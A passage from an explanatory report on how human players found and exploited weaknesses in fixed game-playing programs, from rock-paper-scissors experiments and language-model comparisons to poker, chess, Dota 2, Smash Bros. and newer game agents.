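Sasai and Gunji (2026), in *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference*, reanalysed the public data from both experiments. They included 451 games of at least 50 rounds, which they count as completed. Of these, 244 were against the seven fixed-rule programs and 207 against the adaptive ones. These numbers are higher than Brockbank's 217 and 192, so the samples differ.

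The researchers measured how many rounds in a row a player kept making the same kind of shift. Long runs were much more common against the fixed-rule programs. Across all 15 programs, the average run was longer where people won more often, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings). If players were equally likely to end a run in every round, run lengths would follow an exponential distribution, but for every program a distribution with more very long runs fitted better.

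Part of this result follows from the rules. The best reply to each of the four simplest programs is to make the same shift every round. For example, when a program shifts up from its own last move, a player beats it by shifting up too. Someone who has learned to beat one of these programs will therefore produce long runs, so the correlation largely reflects who had learned. It does show that people keep using a method once it works, and they have no reason to stop when the program never changes.

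Sasai and Gunji see the pattern as support for their model of learning, in which a player regularly replaces her least plausible theory of the opponent with a summary of recent rounds. But in their simulations, a player who repeats a move after winning and changes it after losing also produces long runs against a biased opponent. They acknowledge that the human data don't establish their mechanism.

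### Opponents who are also people

Brockbank also analysed games in which the same two people played each other for 300 rounds, both adapting as they played. Their moves contained complex regularities that an opponent could have used, but two simple ones best explained the winning margins: a preference for certain shifts and a tendency to respond to the opponent's last move in a certain way. The limits he found when people played against programs therefore seem to apply when people play each other as well.

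Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, asked whether some people are better at this than others. They ran three experiments with participants recruited online in the United States. Participants played against programs with stable patterns in the first, programs that chose partly at random in the second, and other people in the third. They also took tests of their ability to understand other minds. One test used stories with questions about beliefs nested up to five levels deep, such as what one character believes that a second thinks that a third believes. Others measured empathy, thinking style, and the ability to recognise emotions from photographs of eyes and to imagine a scene from another position.

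People detected patterns in their opponents' moves, but most of the tests did not predict how well they played, and only the story test was even moderately associated with performance. Factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together, identified two factors related to performance. One combined the story test, emotion recognition and spatial reasoning, and was associated with better play against the partly random programs and against people. The other, linked to interpersonal skills and a rational thinking style, was associated with worse play. These results are correlations, and they give developers little help in predicting which players will find a weakness.

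### Language models against the same programs

Some players can learn to beat the same fixed program much sooner than others. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) ran Brockbank and Vul's experiments with four language models. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 programs, with the same scoring and instructions based on those given to people.

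Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, won more often than people against the fixed-rule programs. Much of their advantage came from reaching a nearly optimal win rate sooner, though people who kept playing eventually reached a similar level. The three models also did better than people against the fifth and sixth rules in the first table but, like everyone else, failed against the seventh. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long record.

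To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short computer program to improve its score. Programs scored higher the better they predicted a player's next move and the simpler they were. The simplest program that predicted people well counted only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept separate counts for each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even more detailed record.

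People easily beat programs that cycle evenly through rock, paper and scissors, even though counting how often each move appears would not help them predict the next one. The program that predicted people's moves could beat them too because it also kept a table of what each move had earned after each pair of last moves. Learning this way is slow because each of the nine pairs has to be learned separately. This would fit the difference in speed, but the programs are hypotheses that match the data and may not describe how people or models actually choose.

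What players know about their opponent may also matter. Wang and colleagues write that participants knew the programs' strategies were fixed, whereas Brockbank mentions only that the opponent would stay the same. Players who know that the rule won't change can rely on evidence from earlier rounds. Without that knowledge, they may suspect that the opponent is thinking and mistake a real pattern for a trap.

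Learners also improve from one generation to the next, so a fixed program that defeats today's learners may not defeat later ones. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study of ten-round games, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. The games in the 2024 study were much shorter, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Keeping notes and sharing them

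The students had enough evidence to learn the seventh rule, but they failed against it because it is difficult to know which tally to keep. If the rule's nine situations came up equally often, each would appear about 33 times in 300 rounds. Once a player has seen a situation five times, the program's most frequent shift there has a better than 99% chance of being the one its rule prescribes. A player who kept the right tally could therefore learn most of the rule in about 50 rounds and win close to 90% of the remaining rounds.

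The experiments gave people little opportunity to work that out. Students played for course credit and took an average of 691 seconds per game, or about 2.3 seconds a round. Each played only one game and couldn't share findings with others who had faced the same program. With more time, one person might have tried several tallies and found the pattern, and anyone she told could have started winning from the first few rounds.

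Rock-paper-scissors also lacks much of what makes other games hard. In chess or poker, a player may need years of experience to recognise an opponent's mistake, and the position where it occurs may come up only rarely. An expert could therefore find weaknesses that these students would miss, but might need many more games to confirm them.

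## Expert players in long matches against programs held fixed

Professional players have the experience that the students lacked, and some have played thousands of hands against one program. But developers sometimes keep changing a program during a match, so a match tests a fixed policy only if the program stayed the same throughout.

| Match | Length | Known changes during the match | Final result |
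|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam Rao against PsOpti1, two-player limit hold'em | 7,030 hands | None | Rao ahead by about 330 small bets |
| Four professionals against Claudico, two-player no-limit hold'em | 80,000 hands | New calculations and altered software | Professionals ahead by 732,713 chips |
| Thirteen professionals, five at a time, against Pluribus, six-player no-limit hold'em | 10,000 hands | None | Pluribus ahead by 48 mbb a hand |
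| Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz, chess | 8 games | Choice of openings | 4–4 |

### Gautam Rao and PsOpti1

PsOpti1, from the University of Alberta, played limit hold'em from a table of probabilities that its makers had calculated in advance. *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (Billings, Burch and colleagues, 2003) describes shrinking the game by a factor of about 100 billion and solving the smaller versions. The program kept no model of its opponent. After the first betting round, it sorted hands into seven groups and assumed both players were equally likely to hold any cards, whatever the earlier betting suggested.

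Rao, known online as "thecount", was the biggest winner in the history of the oldest online poker game. He played PsOpti1 over several days, and the researchers counted his winnings in small bets, each equal to one big blind.

The program had some luck at the start, but Rao then won about 0.2 small bets a hand over the next 2,000 hands. After that he had a run of bad cards and lost 300 small bets in under 400 hands, partly, he thought, because he played below his best. He resumed the next day and lost more. After 3,700 hands he was 200 small bets behind, and he stopped to reconsider his approach.

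Rao usually bet aggressively, which works against people who fold under pressure. PsOpti1 would call to the end of a hand with nothing better than a jack or queen, so his aggression gained him little. He became less aggressive and won 600 small bets in the next 1,100 hands, though he credited some of that to good cards. Because he knew that the program didn't adapt to his habits, he could also test it methodically without being punished for predictable play. His winnings dropped sharply again around hand 5,400, and he finished ahead by an average of just under 0.05 small bets a hand.

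Luck could account for much of this. Billings and colleagues put the typical swing on a single hand at about 6 small bets, which gives a standard deviation of about 500 over the whole match, more than Rao's final lead of 330. From his pause to the end he gained about 530 in 3,330 hands, and a player with no edge would do at least that well about one time in sixteen. The 1,100-hand recovery looks more impressive, since a player with no edge would gain 600 that quickly only about once in 800 tries. But that stretch was the best part of his match, and he lost slightly over the last 2,200 hands.

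The pause also gave him a chance to recover from frustration, so he might have played better even without a new plan. The best evidence that he learned something is that he switched to bluffing less, which is the right response to a program that rarely folds.

Knowing a program's design seems to help players beat it. Billings, who knew the design, won 0.228 small bets a hand from PsOpti1 over 2,872 hands, about two standard errors above zero. Against a related program, PsOpti2, he won 0.017 a hand in his first 1,147 hands and 0.170 in the next 2,880, although this improvement is smaller than its standard error. Another experienced player lost a 1,000-hand match and concluded that the program had learned how he played, though it had no means of learning.

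Billings and colleagues estimated that an expert who understood the program could win at least 0.2 small bets a hand. The games-to-profit formula gives about 2,400 hands for a 95% chance of being ahead at that rate, compared with about 44,000 at the rate Rao achieved.

### Claudico changed during its match

A much longer match took place at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Four leading specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, each played 20,000 hands against it. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the players and dealt each pair the same hands, giving one player the cards that Claudico held against the other. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) is an account by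 one of the program's three developers.

The professionals won by about 92 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand. The margin was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, so the university called it a statistical tie. Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482 (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*).

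Claudico changed during the event. A supercomputer kept calculating closer approximations to equilibrium throughout. According to *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), the developers also tried different versions of its software modules, and partway through they stopped it from making very large bets in the last betting round. These changes amount to patching rather than online adaptation, because Claudico's strategy never adjusted to an individual opponent's style.

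The professionals had plenty of material for studying Claudico. Before the match, they had seen an earlier version, Tartanian7, play. The casino streamed the games online, and users of a poker forum singled out several hands that Claudico had played badly. The forum's discussion of the match had drawn over 230,000 views by September 2015.

Two of those hands exposed the same weakness. Claudico's strategy covered only a limited list of bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program chose one of the two nearest sizes at random and replied as if he had bet that. If the bet is *x* times the pot and the nearest listed sizes are *A* and *B*, with *A* the smaller, the chance of treating it as *A* is

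(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)).

Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest listed options are betting nothing and betting a quarter of the pot. Then *x* is 0.2, *A* is 0 and *B* is 0.25, so the program treats the bet as nothing one time in six. The program then has the wrong pot size, and the error can grow as the hand continues.

In one hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on the list. The rule had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did so. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in about three-quarters of its chips. The fold would have been reasonable in the much smaller pot its strategy assumed. Polk considered this kind of error Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried writes that each such mistake is unlikely, but that they can become costly against people who deliberately provoke them.

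Claudico's very large bets, sometimes about 19,000 chips into a pot of less than 2,000, were a less clear case. Optimal strategy includes some bets like this, but they work best as bluffs when the bluffer holds a card that the opponent would need for a very strong hand. Claudico took little account of this, so the developers removed the bets. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, the bets had been making money for Claudico.

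The professionals' lead grew more slowly towards the end, whereas it should have grown faster if they were steadily learning. The Robot Report put the lead at 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, or 149 mbb a hand. Over the remaining 37,900 hands, the professionals won only 28 mbb a hand.

Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, thought that Claudico had improved. He may be right, but the drop of 121 mbb a hand could easily be luck, because the significance levels imply a standard error of about 50 for the whole match, and so about 100 for the difference between its two halves. Fatigue may also have contributed, since Sandholm described 80,000 hands as about the most that four people could manage in two weeks of full-time play.

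The prize money gave the players little reason to help one another. Each received $10,000, and they shared another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished above the lowest scorer. Li earned about $44,700, while Les, the lowest scorer, earned $10,000. If one player told the others about a weakness in the program and all four then won the same number of extra chips, nobody's payment would change. They may still have cooperated for the sake of the match result.

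### Pluribus at a six-player table

In 2019, Noam Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe its strategy as fixed and say that it does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. During a hand, Pluribus searches for a better strategy for the situation it has reached, but it uses the same method whoever is playing.

Thirteen professionals took part over 12 days, five each day. Each kept the same alias throughout, so players could track an opponent's habits from day to day without knowing who it was. Kim and Les, who had played Claudico, were among them. The weakness they had seen in Claudico was harder to exploit in Pluribus, which generally searched for a new reply to unfamiliar bet sizes, though it still rounded some slightly unusual bets in the first betting round.

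Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm found this significant at the 95% level using a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program was winning. A two-tailed test, which checks for a difference in either direction, would narrowly miss that level. The professionals' lead over Claudico, which was called a "statistical tie", would probably have passed a one-tailed test too, so the statistical evidence for it is roughly as strong as that for the Pluribus result, which was called "superhuman".

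In Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Brown said that Pluribus beats professionals even when they have time to observe it and adapt. Its overall win rate is weak evidence for that. Testing whether the professionals were catching up would require comparing early and late hands, and the standard error of that comparison would be about 50 mbb a hand. Pluribus's advantage could therefore have disappeared halfway through without a clear sign in the results. Each professional also had little time to learn. With five human seats over 10,000 hands, the professionals played 50,000 hands in total, an average of about 3,800 each. Rao had played nearly that many against PsOpti1 before he changed his approach.

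The professionals were paid for their individual performance, as they had been against Claudico. They shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. This gave them a reason to look for weaknesses, but they did not know who else was taking part and had no reason to coordinate.

In a separate test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, so they could observe far more of the program's decisions in each hand. They still lost, by an average of 32 mbb a hand across both players, with a standard error of 15. Smithsonian reports that Elias said he had helped train Pluribus by playing against it and alerting the scientists. If he did this during the 5,000 hands and the scientists acted on what he told them, he was not playing a fixed program.

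### Why the two-player guarantee does not explain this

The two-player guarantee does not extend to six players. As in the three-player poker example, Pluribus could play its part of an equilibrium exactly and still lose money. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player computes a different equilibrium and takes a position from it, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced.

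There is also no proof that Pluribus plays an equilibrium. It learned by playing against copies of itself, using a method that approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but may not in games with more players. The method does guarantee that, in the long run, Pluribus's average performance in training matches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, but this guarantee covers only play against those copies.

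Its success against people must therefore come from how well its strategy works in practice. Two parts of its design make it harder to exploit. When it searches, it allows for each player to switch among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so it avoids plans that work against only one of those ways. It also computes how it would act with every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has, which keeps its bets from revealing its cards.

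The match did not test the program against opponents who worked together. Five players who shared information could all target it, and nothing in its training rules out a joint strategy that would beat it.

### Kramnik studied Deep Fritz in advance

Poker professionals had to learn about their opponents mostly by playing them or watching them play. But Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, could practise against the program Deep Fritz before he played it in October 2002. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, its makers, ChessBase, had to freeze its code several months before the match as a concession to Kramnik. Garry Kasparov knew little about IBM's Deep Blue when he lost to it in 1997.

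Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reposted the organisers' explanation of the match terms. The organisers said they had sent a copy of the program to Kramnik's assistant and would also send the final version. To check that nobody had altered the program, the arbiter could give it a set of test positions and compare its answers with those from before the match. Between games, ChessBase could still adjust the opening book, the program's store of prepared first moves, by adding up to ten half-moves of new analysis and making the program favour different openings already in the book. The organisers published these terms before the attacks of 11 September 2001 led them to postpone the match by a year.

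A critic asked what would stop Kramnik from finding games in which the program lost and repeating them move for move. The organisers replied that this might work once, but ChessBase could choose a different opening for the next game. Their answer addressed replays, but not the possibility that Kramnik would look for a type of position that the program handled badly.

He seems to have found one. ChessBase says he spent a week practising against Fritz, then played conservatively in the match and aimed for long-term advantages that the program did not recognise. *Brains in Bahrain (2002)* lists the results of the first six games.

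| Game | Kramnik's colour | Opening | Moves | Result | Score, Kramnik first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Ruy Lopez | 28 | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | White | Queen's Gambit Accepted | 57 | Kramnik won | 1½–½ |
| 3 | Black | Scotch Game | 51 | Kramnik won | 2½–½ |
| 4 | White | Queen's Gambit Declined | 41 | Draw | 3–1 |
| 5 | Black | Queen's Gambit Declined | 35 | Deep Fritz won | 3–2 |
| 6 | White | Queen's Indian | 34 | Deep Fritz won | 3–3 |

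The last two games were draws. Kramnik's preparation gave him an early lead, but he lost it in the second half, when he had the most experience with the program.

One reason is that Kramnik stopped getting the positions he wanted. After the third game, Frans Morsch, one of Deep Fritz's developers, complained that Kramnik was getting them every time and said that the team had to lure him away from his openings. Kohlmeyer, who reported from the match, recalls in *20 years ago* (2022) that there were no more early queen exchanges in the second half, and that the team had "better programmed" Deep Fritz after two rest days. The published terms did not allow changes to the frozen code, but a different choice of openings could have had this effect. In the sixth game, Deep Fritz came out of the opening with a worse position but kept its queen and other pieces on the board (ChessBase, 2002).

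Kramnik also made mistakes. He blundered a piece in the fifth game and sacrificed one in the sixth for an attack that failed. Kohlmeyer blames tiredness and the extreme heat and humidity. Lack of motivation is less likely, since winning the match would have earned Kramnik $1 million and drawing it still earned him $800,000.

Eight games are too few to separate these causes from chance. If Kramnik and the program were equally strong and each won two of the four decisive games by luck, both of Kramnik's wins would still come before the program's one time in six.

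### Rotating versions and hiding the program

People also caught up with programs in StarCraft II, a real-time war game. In a note to their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm say that programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2 beat top players, who then learned to beat the programs as they gained experience. Their StarCraft example is DeepMind's AlphaStar. They suggest that the programs may have remained beatable because their training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The note gives no match records, so it doesn't show how much practice people needed.

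A developer can slow this learning by rotating several versions of a program. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors programs each play one move 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. The first plays rock most often, the second paper and the third scissors. If the developer picks one at random for each 50-round session and doesn't say which, the players' combined records will show all three moves about equally often, with no overall bias to exploit however many sessions they pool. A player who already knew the three biases could try to work out which version she was facing, but 50 rounds are too few to tell reliably.

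If the developer labels the versions, players can keep a separate record for each and will need about three times as many sessions to learn them all. Rotation also does not protect against a weakness that all the versions share.

Hiding which opponent is the program has a similar effect. Suppose the program favours rock but plays in only a tenth of the games on a site where everyone is anonymous, and the other players have no bias overall. Across all games, rock appears 34% of the time, and always playing paper earns 0.01 points a round instead of 0.1. Detecting an edge one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The aliases in the Pluribus match did not have this effect, because each player kept the same alias from day to day.

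## Programs opened to the public and the wins players found

While a professional match gives a few experts a set number of games against a program, a public release lets thousands of people try it, including some who will try things no expert would consider. Some members of the public have found ways to win that leading professionals missed.

### Three ways to beat a Dota 2 bot

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team tries to destroy the main building in the other's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from both bases at regular intervals along fixed lanes defended by towers. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

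In August 2017, OpenAI took a bot that played one-on-one Dota 2 to The International, the game's annual championship. Sumail, a top one-on-one player, lost to it 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI also let people at the event play the bot. They played over 1,000 games, trying to win by any means they could think of. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of exploit that worked.

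The strangest strategy was creep pulling. Creeps will chase a hero who provokes them, so the player went behind the bot's towers to where its creeps appeared and drew them away. He did this with each new group until dozens were following him around the map. This left the bot's lane undefended and its tower eventually fell, so the player could win without fighting the bot's hero.

Another method used two cheap items. An orb of venom slows whoever the hero hits, and a wind lace makes the hero move faster. Together they gave the player enough of a speed advantage at the start of the game to catch and kill the bot early. He then had to use that head start to kill it again.

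The last method was to attack the bot directly with a spell called a raze, which damages a small area at a set distance in front of the hero, so the player has to stand at the right distance and face the right way. Landing three to five razes in quick succession killed the bot while both heroes were still at their weakest. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill, and that several players with matchmaking ratings between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. At the time, 58% of players had ratings below 3,000.

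The bot had learned by playing against itself, and OpenAI attributes its failures to situations very different from those it had seen. Creep pulling fits that explanation well, since a copy of the bot would have had to start pulling creeps before another copy could learn a defence. The razes fit it less well, because they are a normal part of the game that these players used very skilfully.

OpenAI does not report how many people played, how many games they won or how often they tried each method, so the success rate of creep pulling is unknown. Players did find several weaknesses in a program that had beaten top professionals. OpenAI also repaired other faults in the bot that week, as the section on patching describes.

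### OpenAI Five Arena

By 2019, OpenAI had a program for the full game, OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) then announced that anyone could play it online from 6 p.m. on 18 April until just before midnight on 21 April, Pacific time. The company said it had known that the one-on-one bot could be exploited and wanted to find out whether OpenAI Five could be too.

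OpenAI Five's policy stayed fixed throughout this event, which OpenAI called Arena. During the event, a member of the development team, nadipity, relayed a colleague's answer to a question on Reddit, saying that the program was "not updating at all from the Arena games" and that the team had exported a frozen version a few days earlier. Training continued on a separate copy, but the developers thought the gain from switching to it would be too small to justify the technical risk. Their answer contradicts Packt Hub's report that the bots were continually learning.

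Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the results.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Games | 7,257 |
| Human teams | 3,193 |
| Games OpenAI Five won | 7,215 |
| Wins in which the human team abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| Games human teams won | 42 |
| Human teams with at least one win | 29 |

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games. But human teams often gave up when they were losing, and some left immediately after choosing heroes. OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, so Berner and colleagues counted all of these as wins for it, and they made up over two-fifths of its total wins. Leaving them out gives 4,117 games, of which people won 1.0% instead of 0.6%.

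OpenAI also limited players to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and removed items that let one player control several units at once. Both restrictions reduced the number of unfamiliar situations that players could create.

The first human win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot came after 459 games, just over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes and was accused of cheating (ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*).

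Neither the long wait for that win nor the number of early winners clearly shows that the crowd improved. If people had been able to win 42 games in every 7,257 from the start, they would still have lost the first 459 about 7% of the time. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that three teams had won after the first 1,000 games. If the 29 winning teams had got their first wins at a steady rate throughout the event, about four would have won by then.

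### Why the winning teams won 24% of their games

GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. Because only teams that won are in this group, the figure includes every lucky win and leaves out equally good teams that were unlucky. It therefore does not show that the 29 teams had learned to beat OpenAI Five one time in four.

Suppose 3,000 teams each play six games, and every team has a 0.2% chance of winning each game. Together they will win about 36 of their 18,000 games, and each win will nearly always go to a different team. The teams with at least one win will therefore have a win rate of about 17%, or one game in six, even though they are no better than the teams that lost every game.

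The real winners were probably better than average, but the 24% figure doesn't show by how much. If 42 wins are 24% of their games, they played about 175, or six each. The other teams averaged just over two. A team that plays more games has more chances to become one of the winners. It may also improve with practice, or keep playing because it has already won.

One team won ten games in a row, which is much harder to explain by luck. A team with an even chance in each game would do that only about once in a thousand attempts. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

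Reports disagree about who else won repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mentions three other teams that each won three games in a row. But counting one win for each of the 28 teams leaves only four more wins, enough for at most two teams to reach three.

### The strategy that won ten games

The team that won ten games against OpenAI Five avoided the large battles in which the bots were strongest. According to ONE Esports, the players used split-pushing, or advancing along lanes where the opposing heroes are absent. They attacked buildings and escaped before the bots could catch them, often by making their heroes invisible.

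The players also killed the bots' creeps before they could reach the players' base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so the bots had little chance of winning by attacking the base directly. The players bought items that increased their own damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its main building, and once that was exposed, the players could destroy it quickly.

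OpenAI Five had trained against its own current and earlier versions, which relied heavily on group battles, so it had much less experience of opponents who kept refusing to fight. Players normally detect invisible heroes with items such as wards, which they place on the map, but OpenAI Five used wards badly. A hand-written script controlled when it bought them, and one of the developers said on Reddit that placing them was one of the skills that had been unexpectedly hard to learn.

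Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the scripted parts were a weakness that more training would not remove, but he thought the network could learn to deal with invisibility. During Arena, the system could overcome neither problem, and the same strategy kept working.

### Testing the claim that nobody found an easy exploit

After Arena, Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had catalogued every weakness but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" common in bots programmed by people. Much of the evidence supports him. The winning players had an average rating of 6,500, and OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Players discussed possible exploits on Reddit and Discord, and many streamed their games, so if the ten-win strategy had been easy to copy, more teams should have won repeatedly.

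But the event lasted only 78 hours, and a full game could take 45 minutes, so a strategy perfected on the last afternoon would have had little time to spread. Most teams also didn't practise for long. The average team played 2.3 games, and people spent an average of two and a half hours in Arena, including games alongside the bots. One person spent nearly 30 hours, enough for about 40 full-length games.

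After OG's defeat, its player N0tail said that his team would start winning more often if it played ten games and would win very reliably if it played fifty. Irpan, who quoted him in a blog post written before Arena opened, expected the number of players to matter more than their skill and somebody to find a simple trick for winning. No such trick became widespread in Arena's three days, which were a fair test of Irpan's prediction. N0tail's prediction remained largely untested because few if any teams as strong as OG played fifty games.

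OpenAI had also asked more broadly whether people could reliably beat OpenAI Five at all. Ten wins in a row suggest that one team could. Brockman's claim is compatible with this, since a winning strategy can be hard to carry out and still beat a fixed program every time the same experts use it.

The 99.4% figure is a poor guide to how OpenAI Five performed against stronger opponents, as a later experiment showed. In May and June 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of their training system. Rerun learned by playing against itself and was not designed to look for OpenAI Five's weaknesses, yet it won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

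### Crouching at the edge of the stage

The ten-win strategy required five people who could coordinate their play, but players of another game needed almost no skill to beat a strong program. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game, players score by knocking each other off a platform. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play one character on one stage. The network practised against older versions of itself for two weeks, and the researchers then took a copy to two major tournaments.

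The network played ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th and came out ahead of all of them, with 65 knockouts to 36 in total. But one player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the network stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side.

Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the network had never encountered this behaviour because no earlier version had played that way. They didn't test this explanation, for example by adding crouching opponents to the training. They also don't report how often the trick worked or whether other players copied it. If it worked consistently, one sentence would have been enough to teach it to anyone.

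In the same project, learning programs found a similar exploit against the game's built-in computer opponent. The researchers had trained several of these programs against it before training the network against itself. Some learned to stand near the edge and let the opponent start a two-part attack. The first blow landed, the second missed, and the opponent fell off the stage. The programs took a little damage in exchange for a reliable knockout, and the built-in opponent kept repeating the attack.

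The network's 65–36 record against professionals did little to predict the crouching exploit, because the professionals were trying to outfight it in the usual way, which was the kind of play it had trained on most.

### A poker machine in casinos

Players have a stronger reason to look for a program's weaknesses when they can win money, but they also have a reason to keep what they find secret. Both reasons applied to Texas Hold 'Em Heads Up Poker, a casino machine that played two-player limit hold'em, the game Cepheus later came close to solving. The machine used neural networks that the Norwegian engineer Fredrik Dahl had trained on billions of practice rounds.

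Michael Kaplan profiled the machine for The New York Times in 2013. According to *Texas hold em poker machine built on neural networks*, a summary of his article, the United States had about 200 of them. Dahl described the theory behind the program as "almost paranoid", because it was designed mainly to avoid being exploited. The makers then spent two years weakening it so that players would not walk away. Even so, by one estimate, only about 100 people in the world had a chance of beating it.

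That estimate is hard to interpret because anyone can win a short session by luck, and luck can hide even a professional's edge for tens of thousands of hands. Playing that many hands at a casino machine could take weeks, with real money at stake, so a player with an edge might give up before it showed.

Maxim's *How Vegas Beat the Scientists Who ‘Solved’ Poker to the Punch* quotes Giuffria, one of the people behind the machine, as saying that his program would beat the academics' program. The article reports that newer models were in the Bellagio, the Aria and the Venetian in Las Vegas, and that Giuffria believed the program could protect casinos from any expert attack. He had a commercial interest in making these claims. The casinos' decision to keep the machines is better evidence, since they would probably have removed them if many players had been making money. But a casino could profit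 overall while a few skilled players won steadily and told nobody.

The machine may also have changed over the years. In September 2013 its makers showed an updated version with the likenesses of two famous professionals, as Card Player's *Phil Hellmuth and Johnny Chan Lend Their Likenesses* reported. If the update also changed how the program played, a method that worked on the old machines might have failed on the new ones.

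### Agents from 2025 and 2026

A more recent program, which plays the online war game Generals.io, was open to public play for much longer than OpenAI Five and has a better record of who played it. In the game, two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base, and each can see only the squares next to his own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained the agent by self-play for seven days and then entered it on the game's public one-on-one ladder for two months (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

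The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and 70% of those against players rated 100 or higher. The game creates a new map each time, so opponents could not win by replaying an earlier game.

Only the two strongest human players played enough games for learning to matter, and the agent beat them 189–67 and 32–18. The player who lost 189–67 had 256 games in which to find a repeatable win, far more than N0tail had wanted against OpenAI Five. His 26% win rate suggests that he didn't find one early, but he could still have improved a good deal during the series. For example, winning 19 of the first 128 games and 48 of the last 128 would have produced the same score.

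The other players may still have learned something, even though the agent placed first every week. Its margin could have shrunk, or it could have faced weaker opponents in the later weeks. Still, if the deployed version remained the same, two months in first place is good evidence that no easy way to beat it spread among the leading players.

In the board game Stratego, players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other, so good play requires bluffing. The developers of Ataraxos, a Stratego agent, invited Pim Niemeijer, who had won 15 Dutch championships, to look for its weaknesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that he played 20 games after being told that the agent would not adapt to him. Ataraxos scored 85%, with draws counted as half a win. In 40 further games against a range of players, it won 38 and lost two.

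Niemeijer changed his strategy during the series, but 20 games are too few to detect anything except a large improvement. The difference between his scores in the first and last ten games would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The series does show that a leading player who knew the agent was fixed couldn't find a reliable win in 20 games.

People had more success against a Pokémon agent. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), the agent won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The players reported that the agent was very strong at first but had noticeable lapses in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The paper has no game-by-game record showing how quickly this happened.

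### Comparing the public releases

The five programs that the public could play, or that their developers took to players at events, differed in many ways besides how long they were available.

| Program | Exposure | Human opponents | How methods could spread | Most successful known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot | Over 1,000 games at one event | Number unknown | Among people at the event | Several, from creep pulling to very accurate razes |
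| OpenAI Five | 78 hours, 7,257 games | 15,019 players in 3,193 teams | Reddit, Discord and streams | Split-pushing, which took five skilled and coordinated players |
| Smash Bros. network | Two tournaments | At least ten ranked professionals | Among people at the tournaments | Crouching at the edge, which took almost no skill |
| Casino poker machine | Years, on about 200 machines | Number unknown | Winners had reason to keep quiet | None made public |
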